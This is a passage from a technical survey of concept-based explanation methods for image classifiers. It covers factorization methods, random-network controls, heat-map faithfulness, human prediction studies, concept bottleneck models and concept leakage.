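| Paired directions, restricted movement | 0.82 | 86% | 0.61 |

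The methods rank in the opposite order for influence as they do for precision. PCA's factors were the hardest to match with a label but had the most influence, so a direction that matches a human label well doesn't necessarily have a strong effect on the predictions.

Averaging over every class favors directions that mix concepts. A direction for "bed" should matter for bedrooms and hotel rooms and hardly at all for most other classes, while a direction that mixes beds, trees and water could affect nearly all of them. The paired directions may therefore score lower partly because their concepts are more specific, so PCA's higher scores don't show that it found the concepts the network uses.

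This comparison also used NMF differently from ICE and CRAFT. Those methods use it to find about 25 concepts in one class, whereas the comparison used it to find hundreds in a general collection of images.

### Tests in which the answer is known

Nobody has a list of the concepts an ordinary classifier uses. Researchers can get closer to one by planting a concept in the training data, as Kim and colleagues did by writing captions into their training photographs. They found that TCAV scores closely followed how much each network relied on the captions. But they supplied the caption concept to TCAV themselves, so the experiment doesn't test whether a method could discover it.

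Researchers could test a factorization on the same networks. One factor should highlight the captions, and its contribution to the logit should be large in the networks that lose accuracy without captions and small in the others. The second condition is needed because the captions are in the pictures whether or not the head uses them. Even a factorization that meets both conditions might fail with something like padded cloth, because a printed word is an unusually clear pattern.

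In an experiment with artificial data, Doumanoglou and colleagues chose the writing directions themselves. They generated activation vectors with eight channels from three concepts and two directions of irrelevant variation. Each image had two positions that showed different concepts, and the pair of concepts determined its class. A small network that averaged the positions and applied a linear layer classified 96% of new images correctly.

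Their method recovered all three concepts and their writing directions. When they dropped the requirement that reading directions be perpendicular to the other concepts' writing directions, the detectors still marked exactly the right positions, but the error in the estimated amounts rose from 0.06 to 0.31 and the writing directions became less accurate. A detector can therefore find every position that shows a concept and still be paired with the wrong direction for testing that concept's effect.

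They didn't run NMF, k-means or PCA on these data. They argue that none could succeed because the true writing directions had negative entries, which NMF doesn't allow, and weren't perpendicular, as PCA requires. Their argument is correct for the directions, but NMF might still have marked some of the right positions. The data also followed the model on which their method is based, so the experiment shows that the method works when its assumptions hold.

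In the somewhat more realistic test by Leemann and colleagues, with pictures of coloured shapes, no method came close to recovering all the components.

### Plausible concepts from random networks

An opposite control uses a network that has learned nothing. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested a very large number of places without correcting for chance matches.

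Methods for interpreting neural networks can fail in a similar way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Heap and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and still found features that looked interpretable. The paper's own experiments also use language models. In one, a linear classifier used the activations of BERT, an early language model, to predict whether film reviews were positive. It did better than guessing at every layer, but it was not significantly better at any layer than the same classifier on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The words in a review carry much of the information about whether it is positive, and some of that information remains after a network with random weights processes them.

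There is less evidence from vision models. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that attribution maps of image classifiers can still look plausible after the weights are randomised. CRAFT's concepts for a ResNet50 with random weights mainly reflected colour. A person could easily name a group of orange crops, so people can name concepts even from a network that has learned nothing.

Comparing the trained network with many random ones would give a stronger result than looking at one. The analyst chooses a score, such as how often people agree on a concept's name, and computes it for the trained network and for B random networks. The p-value is

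p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one random network matches the trained one, the value is 2/21, or about 0.095.

What such a test can show depends on which weights the researcher randomises. Randomising all of them tests whether training produced the concept. It can't show whether the head uses the concept, because a random head also computes its logits from the activations, so removing a direction from the activations will usually change its output. To test whether the head uses it, one can keep the trained encoder and randomise only the head. DFF's heat maps would then stay exactly the same, so they can't be evidence about the head, but the importance scores ought to change.

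### Does the heat map mark the pixels that caused the activation?

People name a concept by looking at its heat map or its strongest crops, so the name may be wrong if these show the wrong part of the image. A DFF heat map shows where on the grid a coefficient is high, but the pixels that made it high may be somewhere else.

Suppose a filter's output at each position is the value of the pixel to its left. For a row of five pixels with the values 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, the outputs are 0, 0, 0, 6, 0. The heat map highlights the fourth position, but covering the fourth pixel would not change the activation there, while covering the third would remove it.

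In a deep network, pixels far from a unit's position can affect it. The part of the image that can affect a unit is its receptive field. With 3 × 3 filters, the receptive field is 3 pixels wide in the first layer and 5 in the second. After a pooling layer halves the grid, each further filter widens the field by twice as many pixels as before. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-19, which Collins and colleagues used for DFF, the receptive field is 252 × 252 pixels, larger than the whole 224 × 224 input. DFF draws each position as a square of 16 × 16 pixels, although almost any pixel in the image could have influenced a position near the centre.

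Some pixels usually influence the output more than others. With three layers of filters that are three pixels wide, the central pixel of a row can reach the output by seven routes and the outermost pixel by only one. This may be why DFF's heat maps often fit the outlines of objects fairly well. But training can give large weights to the routes from distant pixels, so a pixel with few routes can still have a large effect. A good fit with an outline therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the pixels inside it caused the activation.

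In vision transformers, attention can bring in information from any patch, so distance does even less to keep information from one part of the image out of the features at another. The "Elsewhere" concept for rabbits, which was active on the background, is an example. *ConEx* produces local explanations only for convolutional networks, on the grounds that the link between tokens and image locations is too weak for its maps.

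*ConEx* deals with part of the problem when it collects examples of a concept. It sends each image through the network with a mask of the segment, and at every layer it keeps only the activations from pixels inside the mask. The surroundings therefore have little chance to affect the concept vector. However, when *ConEx* looks for the concept in a new image, it uses ordinary activations, so the surroundings can affect the map again.

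An analyst can test a concept's map directly by changing the pixels. The map is probably right if the concept's coefficient stays high when the analyst hides everything outside the highlighted region, and falls when the analyst hides the region itself. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) automates a similar check for other kinds of concept explanation. It hides parts of retinal photographs, records how the response for a concept such as "blood vessel" changes, and fits a simpler model that estimates each part's influence. The explanations' reliability varied with the concept and with the system that produced it.

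When pixels are hidden, the network may react to the edges this creates and to the missing context. CRAFT's attribution maps are designed to show which pixels raise a coefficient, which is the right thing to measure, but they have the weaknesses of whatever attribution method the analyst chooses.

### From a direction to a name

Even when a heat map marks the right pixels, the concept could be named in several ways. The trousers in the astronaut picture are white, padded, creased and worn by a person, and any of these properties could have raised the coefficient. The strongest crops don't show which one did if most of them share all four.

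The analyst could measure the coefficient on pictures that have some of these properties but not others, such as white padded jackets, thin dark ski pants, and white bedding with nobody in it. If the jackets and bedding score as high as the trousers did and the dark ski pants score low, "padded white cloth" is the better name. The analyst should also check whether the same pictures change the logit for "shovel" in the expected way, since the coefficient and the logit may respond to different things.

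FACE's result for "gray hair" needs the same scrutiny. People with grey hair tend to have older faces, so the highlighted facial features could represent wrinkles, skin tone or age in general. The highlighted positions could also have receptive fields large enough to include the hair. Changing only the hair colour in photographs of older people would show how much the classifier depends on it, whichever region a concept method highlights.

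## Do these explanations help people predict a model?

If an explanation describes how a classifier decides, someone who has studied the explanation should be better at predicting what the classifier will do with a new picture. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into an experiment that tests whether an explanation is both correct and usable. A list of all the network's weights, for example, would be perfectly faithful but wouldn't help anyone make a prediction.

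### The prediction test

Each participant completes three sessions. In each one, they study five images with the model's predictions and an explanation, and then predict the model's output for seven new images. The explanations are hidden during the test because a heat map could give away the predicted class without revealing how the network reached it. Another group studies the same images and predictions without explanations. The score is

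utility = accuracy with explanations / accuracy without explanations

A utility above 1 means the explanations helped. A control group gets maps of visually striking regions, computed without the model.

The test has three scenarios, each with two classes:

- **Husky or wolf.** The network has learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. It misclassifies half of the pictures shown, so a participant who just recognises the animals will predict the network correctly only half the time.
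- **Leaves.** The leaves come from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape, so they have to learn subtler cues, such as the veins or the leaf margin.
- **Kit fox or red fox.** The pictures come from ImageNet, and a ResNet50 misclassifies half of them. The explanations should help people understand why.

Colin and colleagues tested six attribution methods on 1,150 people. Fel and colleagues later ran the same test on ACE and CRAFT with new groups of 22 to 32 people, whom they compared with the earlier groups. They also tested a version of CRAFT that showed the concepts without the heat maps that locate them in each image. The table gives the utility scores.

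| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Best attribution method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

For huskies and wolves, average accuracy was 62% without explanations and 94% with CRAFT. This put CRAFT's utility close to the maximum of 1/0.616 ≈ 1.62. The heat maps helped here, since CRAFT's utility was only 1.38 without them.

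CRAFT's lead on leaves is too small to mean much. Its group averaged 86.1%, compared with 85.0% for the best attribution group, a difference of about a quarter of one test image per person. On foxes, CRAFT's group averaged 52%, lower than the 60% for people who had seen no explanation. Fel and colleagues don't report significance tests for these comparisons.

### Why did wolves work and foxes fail?

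Colin and colleagues looked for a property of the attribution maps that would explain when they help. Faithfulness, measured by deleting the most important pixels, didn't predict how useful the maps were, and if anything the relation was slightly negative. Faithfulness may still matter, because the deletion score may measure it badly or people may find the more faithful maps harder to read. Simpler maps were more useful in one scenario, but simplicity didn't explain the failure on foxes.

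The best predictor was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. If a map highlights the ears of both foxes, it doesn't show people whether the network responds to the ears' width, colour or pointed tips. Colin and colleagues suggest that attribution maps fail in such cases because they show where the evidence is but not what it is.

CRAFT was designed to show what a model sees as well as where it looks, yet it scored lower on foxes than all six attribution methods. Showing both was therefore not enough to help people predict the model, at least when the "what" came as image crops. Crops of kit fox ears and red fox ears may look as similar to an untrained person as the highlighted regions did.

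The background rule is also much easier to learn. It depends on one cue that anyone can name and check in a new picture, so a few examples can be enough. The fox errors may have several causes, and 15 training images may not cover them. In his thesis, Fel also considers whether the problem lies partly in the networks, and whether training them to rely on the same evidence as people would make them easier to explain.

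The benchmark can't separate these possibilities because the scenarios differ in their networks and images as well as in the rule to be learned. A clearer test would be to train two networks on the same fox pictures, one with a planted background bias and one without, and explain both with the same method.

### A second study with different results

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 465 people and adapted the image sets, replacing the leaves with otters and beavers. Their method, VisionLogic, selects the few channels in the last layer that are enough to reproduce a prediction. It then blurs parts of the image until a selected channel falls below a threshold, and shows people the region where blurring had this effect. The table gives the utility scores.

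| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

CRAFT's utility for huskies and wolves was 1.53 in its designers' study and 0.89 here. The two studies used different images and recruited people from different websites, so the second isn't an exact replication of the first. Still, the results show that CRAFT's success in detecting bias doesn't automatically carry over to a new version of the same task. In each study, the researchers' own method came first in the husky and wolf scenario, so a comparison by researchers with no method of their own would be valuable.

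The scores are also hard to compare because the baselines differ. People without explanations correctly predicted the fox classifier's output 86% of the time in this study, compared with 60% in the earlier one. With a baseline of 86%, even perfect predictions would give a utility of only 1.17. The classifier was evidently much easier to predict on the new fox images, perhaps because it got more of them right.

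Geng and colleagues also criticise the earlier statistics. The usual tests assume roughly normal distributions, but accuracy can't exceed 100% and many participants scored close to that limit. Using rank-based tests, they found that VisionLogic was significantly better than every other condition for huskies and wolves. For otters and beavers, they reported that it was significantly better than ACE and CRAFT. No method beat the baseline on foxes.

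### Concepts that look coherent

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the crops for a CRAFT concept belong together. They showed people five crops from the same class, one of which came from a different concept, and asked them to find the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Thirty-six people who worked in machine learning and 37 who didn't each did 15 trials with concepts and 15 with sub-concepts. CRAFT finds sub-concepts by splitting a concept at an earlier layer.

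| Participants | Concepts | Sub-concepts | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 70.19% | 74.81% | 0.18 |
| Laypeople | 61.08% | 67.03% | 0.043 |

Both groups did much better than chance, so the concepts were fairly coherent. The evidence that splitting them helps is weaker. The improvement is less than one additional intruder out of 15. Only the laypeople's p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it would not pass the threshold of 0.025 required by a standard correction for two comparisons.

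In a second task, people saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which group it fit better. They chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. This is somewhat expected, because a smaller group of similar crops will usually look like a better match for one of its members.

Showing that people find a concept coherent doesn't show that it helps them predict the model. To find an intruder, people only have to see which crops look alike, whatever the network predicts. Crops of fox ears could form a coherent concept without helping anyone predict whether the network will output "kit fox" or "red fox". Even the colour groups that CRAFT found in a network with random weights could probably pass an intruder test.

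People can also find the right intruder for different reasons. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a study with 72 people in which one intruder was both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. Someone who thought the concept was "not a bird" and someone who thought it was "not black" would both answer correctly but expect different things from the next picture. Participants also had to name concepts in one or two words, which can reveal such disagreements.

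### Who names a concept?

CRAFT's designers usually named the concepts in their published examples themselves. They write that the concepts for "chain saw" "seem to be" the engine, the blade, a human head and so on. They acknowledge that some concepts are hard to label and that labelling can introduce confirmation bias. A person who expects a saw blade may overlook the crops that don't show one.

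Agreement between people is a useful check, but it depends on how researchers measure it. For ACE's concepts, Ghorbani and colleagues counted only identical words and synonyms. *ConEx* describes a study in which 58 people wrote one or two words for each concept they recognised. The researchers converted the descriptions into vectors and averaged the cosine similarity between pairs of people. This method treats near-synonyms such as "tyre" and "wheel" as similar, but it may do the same for "grey hair" and "black hair", which would lead to different predictions. The score also leaves out the concepts people found most confusing, because they didn't describe those they couldn't recognise.

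Some concepts are clear but have no obvious name. *FaCT* asked people to rate the interpretability of 46 collections of images from 1 to 5, and the survey's instructions include an example of such a concept. The instructions also show a concept that looks like "black" until one notices that only part of the black area is highlighted. A good name therefore has to apply where the concept is present and not where it is absent.

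The name a person gives a channel can also depend on which images they see. Geng and colleagues found a channel in ResNet-50 that responded to both fox ears and church tops, possibly because both are triangular. A person who saw only the fox pictures would call it "fox ears" and could not predict its response to a church.

### Names from vision-language models

Naming by hand is impractical for a dictionary with thousands of concepts. A vision-language model, which relates pictures to text, can describe the strongest crops automatically, and Fel and colleagues suggest using image captions this way. Automatic naming is fast and can draw on a larger vocabulary than a labelled data set such as Broden.

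However, the naming model is given the same ambiguous crops as a person. A caption usually describes the most prominent object, while the concept may respond to its texture, its outline or something behind it. For the channel above, captions such as "a fox" and "a church" would be accurate but leave out the triangular shape. A model limited to a fixed list of names also has to output the closest word even if none fits. The associations it has learned between words and pictures may also differ from the classifier's.

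One can test a concept's name by using it to predict the concept's coefficient on new crops. Suppose 50 of 200 new crops show ski pants, and the coefficient is high for 40 of these 50 and for 60 of the other 150. Predicting a high coefficient wherever there are ski pants is then right 80% of the time, but it finds only 40 of the 100 crops with a high coefficient. A broader name might cover more of them.

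Asking people whether an explanation sounds right is a weaker test than asking them to predict the model's output. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a system that uses large language models to score candidate concepts. Volunteers rated whether its explanations were visually identifiable, described the image faithfully, and had a clear causal relationship to the prediction. They could judge the first two by looking at the image, but they couldn't see what caused the prediction, so the third rating measures how plausible the cause seemed. The model had classified all the sampled images correctly, which probably made sensible concepts seem more convincing as causes.

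### How many concepts can people use?

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how people cope with longer explanations. They explained a scene classifier with weighted sums of labelled concepts. For each image, participants ticked the concepts they saw, and the interface added up the weights to give a score for each of four classes. A comparison group saw ten example images per class instead. The study had 125 participants across all groups.

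| Explanation | Median time per image | Present concepts recognised | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

For the concept explanations, participants tick the concepts they see in the image, and the class with the highest resulting score is the prediction. Ramaswamy and colleagues selected images for which ticking the concepts correctly would give the right class, so the errors came from concepts that participants missed or wrongly ticked.

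For example, one explanation of the class "bedroom" gives a bed a weight of +4.2, a sofa −1.3, a television −0.9 and a chair −0.8. A room with all four objects scores 1.2, but a person who overlooks the sofa and the television gets 3.4. That mistake could easily lead them to predict "bedroom" when the model chooses another class.

Concept explanations had at most a small advantage over example images. The gap between eight concepts and examples was 4.8 points, with a standard error of about 8 points because individual results varied so much. People also preferred short explanations. Offered 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and shown how many predictions each version explained correctly, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using at most 32.

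These concepts already had names, so the study doesn't show how many unnamed groups of crops people can handle. The number may well be lower, because people would also have to work out what each group means. CRAFT's 25 concepts per class are near the recommended limit, and *ConEx* showed only the ten most influential concepts per class in its user study. A shorter list is easier to use but leaves out part of the logit. The full "bedroom" explanation has 37 concepts, most with small weights whose combined effect can still be significant.

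### The probe images change the explanation

Methods that use labelled concepts need a probe data set of images with concept labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two of these data sets, ADE20k and Pascal. The top concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Someone who had studied the Pascal explanation would look for the wrong things in a new picture of a hockey arena.

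The choice of image collection also affected other methods. Network Dissection gave very different labels to about half of 123 channels when it used ADE20k instead of Pascal. One channel was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Concept activation vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1 across the two collections, although both sets of vectors detected their concepts well. One likely reason is that the collections contain different things. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

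Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many concepts were harder for a network to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. The explanation for "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, and a linear classifier detected all five less reliably than the scene classifier recognised bathrooms. It's therefore doubtful that the network recognises a bathroom by first detecting these objects.

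Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using probe images that resemble the training data. This advice also makes sense for DFF and CRAFT, although those methods don't need images with concept labels.

### Can a convincing explanation mislead people?

Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, and the control maps give some evidence for this. The maps contain no information about the model, and they lowered accuracy in two of the three scenarios in both studies. But they showed only striking regions, so they don't show whether a wrong explanation made of coherent, plausible concepts would also do harm.

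Studies of railway safety have examined whether people notice when concepts fit badly. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025) describes a model that classifies a scene of children playing soccer beside railway tracks as dangerous. If the concept images show people doing other things beside the tracks, the model may have learned a useful generalisation, but if they show people far from the tracks, it may not have learned what makes the scene dangerous. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants saw a railway scene, the model's decision and five concept images, and rated the model's performance on a 100-point scale. The concept images either matched the scene or differed from it in particular features.

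Such ratings can show whether people notice a visible mismatch, but an unfaithful explanation may not have one, and it can even improve predictions. Suppose a network relies on snow to recognise wolves, but the explanation shows pine trees. If pictures with and without snow are equally common, and pines appear in 90% of the snowy ones and 10% of the others, people who learn the wrong rule will still predict the network correctly 90% of the time. With the earlier baseline of 62%, the utility would be about 1.46. People would discover the mistake only when they saw snow without pines or pines without snow.

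A more direct experiment would give people coherent concepts that are known to be wrong. For the husky and wolf network, these could be crops of muzzles and ears, which fit the pictures and match what most people expect. Anyone who trusted them would identify the animals correctly and would therefore predict the network's output correctly only half the time, which gives a utility of about 0.81.

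## Can a model be built to decide through its concepts?

An explanation of an already trained network can include concepts that the network doesn't use. One way to avoid this is to use a concept bottleneck model, which first estimates how strongly each concept on a list is present in the image, then computes the class scores from these estimates alone.

Koh and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. In an example that Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, take from that work, the model grades the severity of disease in knee X-rays using concepts such as joint space and bone spurs. If the model misses a bone spur, a doctor can correct that value and have the model compute the grade again. Training minimises the sum of two errors:

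class error + λ × concept error

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. The concept error requires someone to label the concepts in the training images, which is expensive.

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model reuses a network that has already been trained. It keeps the encoder g fixed and replaces the head with two small parts. A concept layer r reads the concept coefficients u from the activations a = g(x), and a classifier, usually linear, computes the logits from u:

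u = r(a), logits = uV + b

where V contains each concept's weight for each class. Suppose the concept layer reads fur with the weights (0.5, 0, 0) and grass with (0, 1/3, 0). The activation vector (2, 3, 2) then gives coefficients of 1 and 1. If a class has a weight of 2 for fur and −1 for grass, its logit is 1. The texture channel has no effect, because neither concept reads it.

### FaCT and layers that add up

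Concept contributions are normally exact only just before a linear head. *FaCT* makes them exact at earlier layers too, by using B-cos layers. A B-cos unit has no added constant, its weight vector w has length 1, and its output for an input x is

(w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

With B = 2, w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 0), the dot product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is their product, 1.8. Multiplying the input by the weights (0.36, 0.48) would give the same result. These effective weights change with the input, but for any one input the layer computes a weighted sum. A chain of such layers is also a weighted sum, so each logit splits exactly into contributions from any earlier layer, with no constant left over.

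FaCT inserts a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without bias terms into the network and passes the SAE's reconstruction to the next layer in place of the original activations. Anything the SAE fails to reconstruct is lost, so the logits depend only on the concept coefficients. FaCT uses existing B-cos versions of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, and trains only the SAEs, which have 8,192 or 16,384 concepts each.

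The same arithmetic connects concepts to pixels and to concepts in other layers. In one picture of a school bus, a yellow concept contributed 4.3% of the logit, and a curve concept in an early layer contributed 2.9% of the coefficient of a "wheel" concept in a later layer. The pixel contributions add up to a concept's coefficient, so they can show evidence that lies away from the grid position where the concept is active, which an enlarged heat map of the coefficients can't do.

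All classes share the same concepts, which helps when the network confuses two classes. When it classified a basketball picture as volleyball, concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to the logits of both classes. CRAFT, which factorizes each class separately, produced two unlinked floor concepts, one for each class.

Exact contributions still don't show how the output would change if a concept were absent. In the B-cos unit above, the two entries of the input (3, 4) contribute 1.8 and 3.2 to the output of 5. Setting the second entry to zero lowers the output to 1.08, a drop of 3.92 instead of 3.2, because the effective weight of the first entry changes too.

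In the deletion tests where FaCT's contributions beat slopes and Sobol indices, part of the steep drop at early layers came from a few concepts that were active in every image. The designers suspect these are average activation vectors. The contributions kept their lead when these concepts were protected from deletion. But the Sobol indices were at a disadvantage because the large number of concepts limited the designers to 4 sampling designs per image, compared with 32 in CRAFT, and even those 4 required more than 32,000 passes.

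On ImageNet, *FaCT* reports that adding SAEs to B-cos networks lowers accuracy by less than 3% at the layers it selected. This doesn't include any accuracy lost by replacing ordinary layers with B-cos layers. The SAEs add little computation. A DenseNet-121 took 104 seconds to process 50,000 images without an SAE and at most 112 seconds with one.

### Measuring whether a concept is consistent

Human part labels are a poor test of FaCT's concepts because many of the concepts match no labelled part. The FaCT paper proposes the C²-score, which uses DINOv2's activations instead. For each image that activates a concept, the method averages DINOv2's activation vectors over the pixels, weighting each pixel by its contribution to the concept. It then averages the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors over pairs of images, giving more weight to images where the concept is strong, and subtracts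 the value obtained with random pixel maps.

The subtraction matters because pictures of one class resemble each other anyway. Random maps had an average cosine of about 0.40 within a class and almost zero across all of ImageNet. A concept that occurs in only one class with an average cosine of 0.5 therefore scores about 0.1, while a concept with an average cosine of 0.37 across many classes scores nearly 0.37.

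In ResNet-50's last block, FaCT's concepts had a C²-score of 0.37, compared with 0.09 for single B-cos channels. In a user study, all 38 participants ranked the concepts in a fairly similar order to the score, with a correlation above 0.4 for 33 of them. But a high score only means that the highlighted regions have similar DINOv2 features. A concept for a property that those features barely capture would score badly however consistent it was.

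### CFM puts words on patches

Concepts from an SAE have no names, but those learned from CLIP can be matched to words because CLIP represents images and text in the same space. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) builds a concept bottleneck by training an SAE on CLIP's activations, naming each concept after the word whose text vector is closest to the concept vector, and fitting a linear classifier to the concept coefficients. The method treats each image as a whole, so it doesn't show where in the image each concept appears.

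Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) do this for each image patch in *CFM*. They presented the model at a conference in September 2026, according to idw's press release *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026). CFM leaves CLIP unchanged and adds a small layer and an SAE. The layer reduces noise by averaging CLIP's vectors over patches that DINO treats as similar. The SAE has 8,192 concepts, about 12 of them active per patch, and its training images come from a collection of roughly 12 million web pictures. Each task then needs its own output stage, such as a linear classifier.

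The SAE's training objective puts the concepts in order from general to specific:

minimise Σⱼ ‖a − u[1:lⱼ]W‖²

Here u[1:lⱼ] keeps the first lⱼ coefficients and sets the rest to zero. The first few concepts have to reconstruct the activations by themselves, then a larger group including them has to do so, and so on. Early concepts therefore tend to be broad, and later ones add detail.

This makes the later concepts hard to name. Suppose a broad concept for turtles has the vector (3, 0), and a later concept adds (0, 1) for leatherback turtles. If the text vector for "leather" is (0, 1) and the one for "leatherback turtle" is (3, 1), the later concept's own vector matches "leather". CFM adds the parent concept's vector before matching, which gives (3, 1) and correctly matches "leatherback turtle".

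To find a concept's parents, CFM checks which other concepts are active on the same patches. If a "shell" concept has coefficients of 3 and 1 on two patches, and "turtle" is active only on the first, the score for "turtle" as its parent is 3/4. CFM accepts the pair if this score exceeds a threshold. People rated most of the resulting pairs as mostly or fully related. GPT-5.5, a language model that also accepts images, agreed with the direction of about 80% of the pairs that were consistent and related.

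The evidence for the names is weaker. The names were closer to people's descriptions than randomly drawn names were, which is an easy standard to meet. In a second test, GPT-5-mini judged whether the ten strongest concept names for a picture described something in it, and CFM did better than earlier methods. However, a shell concept wrongly named "sand" would pass this test on any picture of a turtle on a beach. Wittenmayer and colleagues acknowledge that the naming could be better.

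CFM loses little accuracy. On ImageNet, a linear classifier on its concepts reached 78.9%, compared with 80.2% for one on CLIP's own activations. On Places365, a dataset of scene images, the classifier on CFM's concepts did slightly better, at 55.4% compared with 55.1%. When outlining objects named in text, CFM averaged 41.3% IoU over eight tests, compared with 41.4% for the same smoothed CLIP activations without an SAE. Users can also edit the concepts. In one example, removing the "cake" concept removed mention of the cake from a picture's caption but kept the drink.

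Unlike FaCT, CFM doesn't trace concepts back to pixels. Information from other patches can also affect its heat maps through the added averaging, as well as through attention.

### Extracting concepts, then learning them again

In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations of an ordinary image classifier. For each concept the SAE finds, they show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't, and ask for a short name that isn't a class name.

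They treat this name only as a hypothesis, so they don't use the SAE's coefficients in the final model. Instead, GPT-4.1 marks the named concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images, and a new concept layer learns to predict these labels from the original encoder's activations. A linear classifier with few non-zero weights then computes the logits. Naming and labelling cost 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts.

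To keep explanations short, they control the number of contributing concepts (NCC). For one image and class, they count the fewest concepts that together make up 95% of the absolute contributions to the logit. If the contributions are 4, −3, 2, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, the absolute total is 10 and the first four reach 9.5, so the count is four. NCC is the average of this count over all images and classes. The MIT News article *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* describes a limit of five concepts for each prediction, but because NCC is an average, an NCC of 5 allows some predictions to use more. The remaining 5% of the contributions can also decide a close case.

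The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column averages the results for NCC values of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

| Images | Original network | Bottleneck, NCC 5 | Bottleneck, NCC 5 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 76.67 | 73.70 | 74.18 |
| ISIC2018 (skin lesions) | 79.37 | 72.75 | 75.51 |
| ImageNet | 76.15 | 72.18 | 73.64 |

The bottleneck was more accurate than the earlier ones in the comparison at equal NCC, but the original network was always more accurate still. Limiting NCC can greatly reduce accuracy. With CLIP's vision transformer, the model from *Discover-then-Name* scored 60.2% on ImageNet at an NCC of 5, but 79.5% in the comparison in *CFM*, which doesn't control NCC. CFM's own 78.9% was also measured without a limit on NCC, so we don't know from it how accurate the model would be with explanations short enough for a person to read.

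A short explanation can help find errors. In one skin picture, the model wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" and predicted a basal cell carcinoma. Setting that concept to zero changed the prediction to the correct class. But the explanation doesn't show why the model detected the nests. De Santis and colleagues point out that the concept layer's predictions are still a black box.

### Information that a name doesn't mention

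A bottleneck can pass on more information than its concept names suggest, which is called leakage. Suppose a concept called "wing" has a coefficient of 0.9 for every sparrow and 0.8 for every gull. A person would read both as "a wing is present", but a classifier can separate the birds perfectly with a threshold of 0.85. The logit depends on the "wing" coefficient, but the presence of a wing doesn't distinguish the two classes.

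De Santis and colleagues tested for leakage by replacing the concept names with random words. An earlier bottleneck model used an object detector to find each concept, but only in images of the classes assigned to that concept. Learning such a concept is almost the same as learning the class. With one or two concepts per prediction, that model came close to the original network's accuracy on CUB, whether the names were real or random. Their own model labels each concept across classes. It did better with real names than with random words when three to five concepts contributed, but the difference almost disappeared with ten or more. The accuracy gained from longer explanations may therefore depend little on what the names mean.

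*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) measures leakage using mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Its concepts-task leakage score is how much more information the model's concept values give about the class than the true concepts do. If sparrows and gulls are equally common, knowing that a bird has a wing gives 0 bits of information about which it is. If the model's wing coefficient is always 0.9 for one and 0.8 for the other, the coefficient gives 1 bit, all of which is leakage.

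The interconcept leakage score measures the extra information that the concept values contain about each other. If the "wing" coefficient is slightly higher for birds with yellow beaks, correcting the "beak" value by hand leaves information about the beak in the "wing" value. Parisini and colleagues define this score for each pair of concepts and average it over pairs. They report that both scores strongly predict how a model behaves when someone corrects its concepts, and that they predict this better than existing measures.

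Both scores compare the model's concepts with true labels, so they suit models with a fixed, labelled list of concepts. Nobody has true labels for thousands of concepts from an SAE. Limiting the NCC needs no labels, so it's more practical, but it doesn't remove leakage.

### Correct classes from wrong concepts

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) explains why even meaningless concepts can give high accuracy. For example, a layer might have two channels, a₁ and a₂, and two arbitrary readings, a₁ + a₂ named "spicy" and a₁ − a₂ named "loud". Half the sum of the readings is a₁ and half their difference is a₂, so a classifier can recover the activations from the readings and apply the original head.

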